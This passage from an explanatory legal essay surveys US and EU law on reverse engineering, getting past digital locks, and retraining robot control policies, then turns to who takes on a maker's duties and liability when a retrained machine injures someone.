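Trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering. A policy's weights can be a trade secret if they are valuable because they are secret and the maker has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret. But the law only forbids acquiring a secret by improper means. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 excludes reverse engineering from its definition of improper means. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to observe, study, disassemble and test a product that is on public sale or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to.

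Someone who buys a robot and reads its weights is therefore in a much better legal position than someone who uses a stolen prototype or a checkpoint leaked by an employee. The law is less clear about querying a policy on the maker's server. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a competitor had used a bot to collect a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website, and a US appeals court held that the public availability of each quote didn't automatically make it proper to take so many. A court might view millions of queries to a policy the same way.

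Copyright normally protects the software around the network, but it is unsettled whether it also protects the weights, because a training algorithm produced them. A behavioural clone contains none of the original's weights or code, so a copyright claim against it would probably be weaker than one against a copied file.

### Contracts and digital locks

Contracts can take away some of this freedom. American courts have enforced terms that ban reverse engineering, as a federal appeals court did for a software licence in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). The EU's 2009 Software Directive limits such terms more. Under it, a contract can't stop a lawful user from studying how a program behaves while running it, or from decompiling the parts needed to make other software work with it. But the directive covers computer programs, and a file of weights may not count as one. A contract normally binds only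 the people who agreed to it, which may not include a second-hand buyer of the machine.

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids breaking a digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, even when using the locked material would otherwise be legal. Encrypting the policy together with its copyrighted software can therefore give the maker a legal claim that trade-secret law doesn't provide.

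The statute has exceptions for interoperability, encryption research and security testing. The Librarian of Congress adds temporary exemptions every three years, and the current ones run until October 2027:

- **Vehicles.** Owners of cars, tractors and boats may get past locks to diagnose, repair or lawfully modify them.
- **Consumer devices.** The exemption covers diagnosis, maintenance and repair. Repair means restoring the device to its original specifications, so retraining a home robot to cope with a weaker motor might qualify, while retraining it to move faster probably wouldn't.
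- **Security research.** Researchers may get past locks on lawfully acquired devices to test them for flaws in good faith, with conditions on how they do it.

Industrial robots have no general repair exemption. In 2024, the Copyright Office considered a wider exemption for commercial equipment but recommended it only for machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants. It also recommended against an exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI. The temporary exemptions don't allow anyone to sell tools for breaking locks, so an owner with the right to repair a machine may have no lawful way to buy them.

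EU law gives repairers somewhat more freedom. In *Top System* (2021), the EU's highest court decided that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, within any limits set by the contract. Since July 2026, under the Right to Repair Directive, makers of certain goods may not use contracts, hardware or software to obstruct repair unless they have a legitimate reason. But the goods covered are mostly household products such as washing machines and phones.

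### Who is responsible for a changed system?

Under the EU AI Act, someone who changes an AI system can take over its maker's legal duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens to anyone who does one of these things:

- puts their own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk

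The EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the maker didn't plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. Retraining a policy without the maker's involvement could easily meet this definition. The original maker then has to cooperate with the new provider and supply necessary information, unless it clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. This duty doesn't override trade secrets, so an outside party may still not get the training data. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office is still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

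These duties don't apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The rules will cover systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, and retraining might be such a change.

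Article 25 may never directly cover most robots. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the same regulation moved machinery to a part of the Act where sector-specific law sets most of the requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* says the aim was to avoid overlapping rules. Few of the Act's articles apply to products in that group, which already included cars and aircraft, and Article 25 isn't one of them. A robot used in critical infrastructure could still come under Article 25 by the other route.

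For ordinary industrial robots, the more important law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the old machinery directive in January 2027. Under a similar rule, a person who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties. The modification can be digital, but it counts as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk enough to require new protective measures. Adapting the balancing robot to its new motor might not count if the robot stayed as stable as before, but it probably would if the robot now needed a guard rail around it.

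### Who pays when a retrained machine hurts someone?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products marketed or put into service after 9 December 2026. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that software, including AI systems, now counts as a product.

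According to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. Mondaq's *Who's Liable Now?* adds that software updates and reconfigurations can count as substantial modifications. The directive also covers putting a modified product into service, so a company that retrains its own robots may count as their manufacturer even if it never sells them. A hobbyist who retrains a robot at home is less likely to, though national negligence law would still apply.

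Suppose a repair firm retrains a used balancing robot, sells it in 2027, and the robot injures someone. If the new policy made the robot fall on the person, the firm is liable as the manufacturer. If a battery fire caused the injury, the firm can defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part its modification didn't affect. A robot first sold before the new rules apply would normally stay under the old ones, but Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later substantial modification can bring it under the new rules.

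The original maker may still be liable. It can usually avoid liability for a defect that arose after the sale, but not if the defect comes from software still under its control or from missing safety updates. According to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a maker that can still send updates still has control of the software. Weak cybersecurity can also count as a defect, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the maker's liability. An outsider's unauthorised retraining is probably outside the maker's control, but a maker that left its robot easy to tamper with might still have to defend that choice in court.

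The rules will take effect at different times across Europe. In June 2026, Hungary was the only member state that had adopted its national law, and Ireland hadn't published a draft by 4 December. The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so each country still sets its own rules for claims based on fault. Britain's Law Commission has proposed extending strict liability to software, but its consultation runs until January 2027 and the law hasn't changed yet.

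### Secrecy, repair and outside testing

The new liability rules reward good security, which gives makers a reason to lock their machines. But they also let a court order a maker to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, if an injured person has a plausible case. If the maker doesn't comply, the court can presume that the product was defective. An injured person might therefore get a policy's test records without anyone extracting the policy. A researcher who wants to find a fault before it hurts someone can't use these rules to get the records.

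Makers could give researchers access to a policy without publishing its weights. Researchers would sign a confidentiality agreement and use an interface that returns the policy's true actions for every input, including dangerous ones. However, the maker would choose the testers and could restrict what they publish.

Many repairs don't require the weights either. An owner whose machine has a weak motor mainly needs to know the order and units of the inputs and actions, and to have permission to add a small correction before the commands reach the motors. A maker could document the interface, let owners approve their own software on their own machines, and still keep the policy encrypted. Someone else with physical access could use the same feature, so the machine would have to show clearly that it was running modified software. For products near the end of their life, the maker could leave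 the signing keys with a third party, who would release them if support stops.

The value of secrecy depends on the policy. Keeping a policy like the hopper's secret protects about 12 hours of computing and can leave an owner with a machine that nobody can fix. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a policy contains years of private driving data, or when an enemy could exploit the policy's mistakes to defeat a weapon. Even then, the maker could publish the units of the inputs without revealing much of what it paid for.
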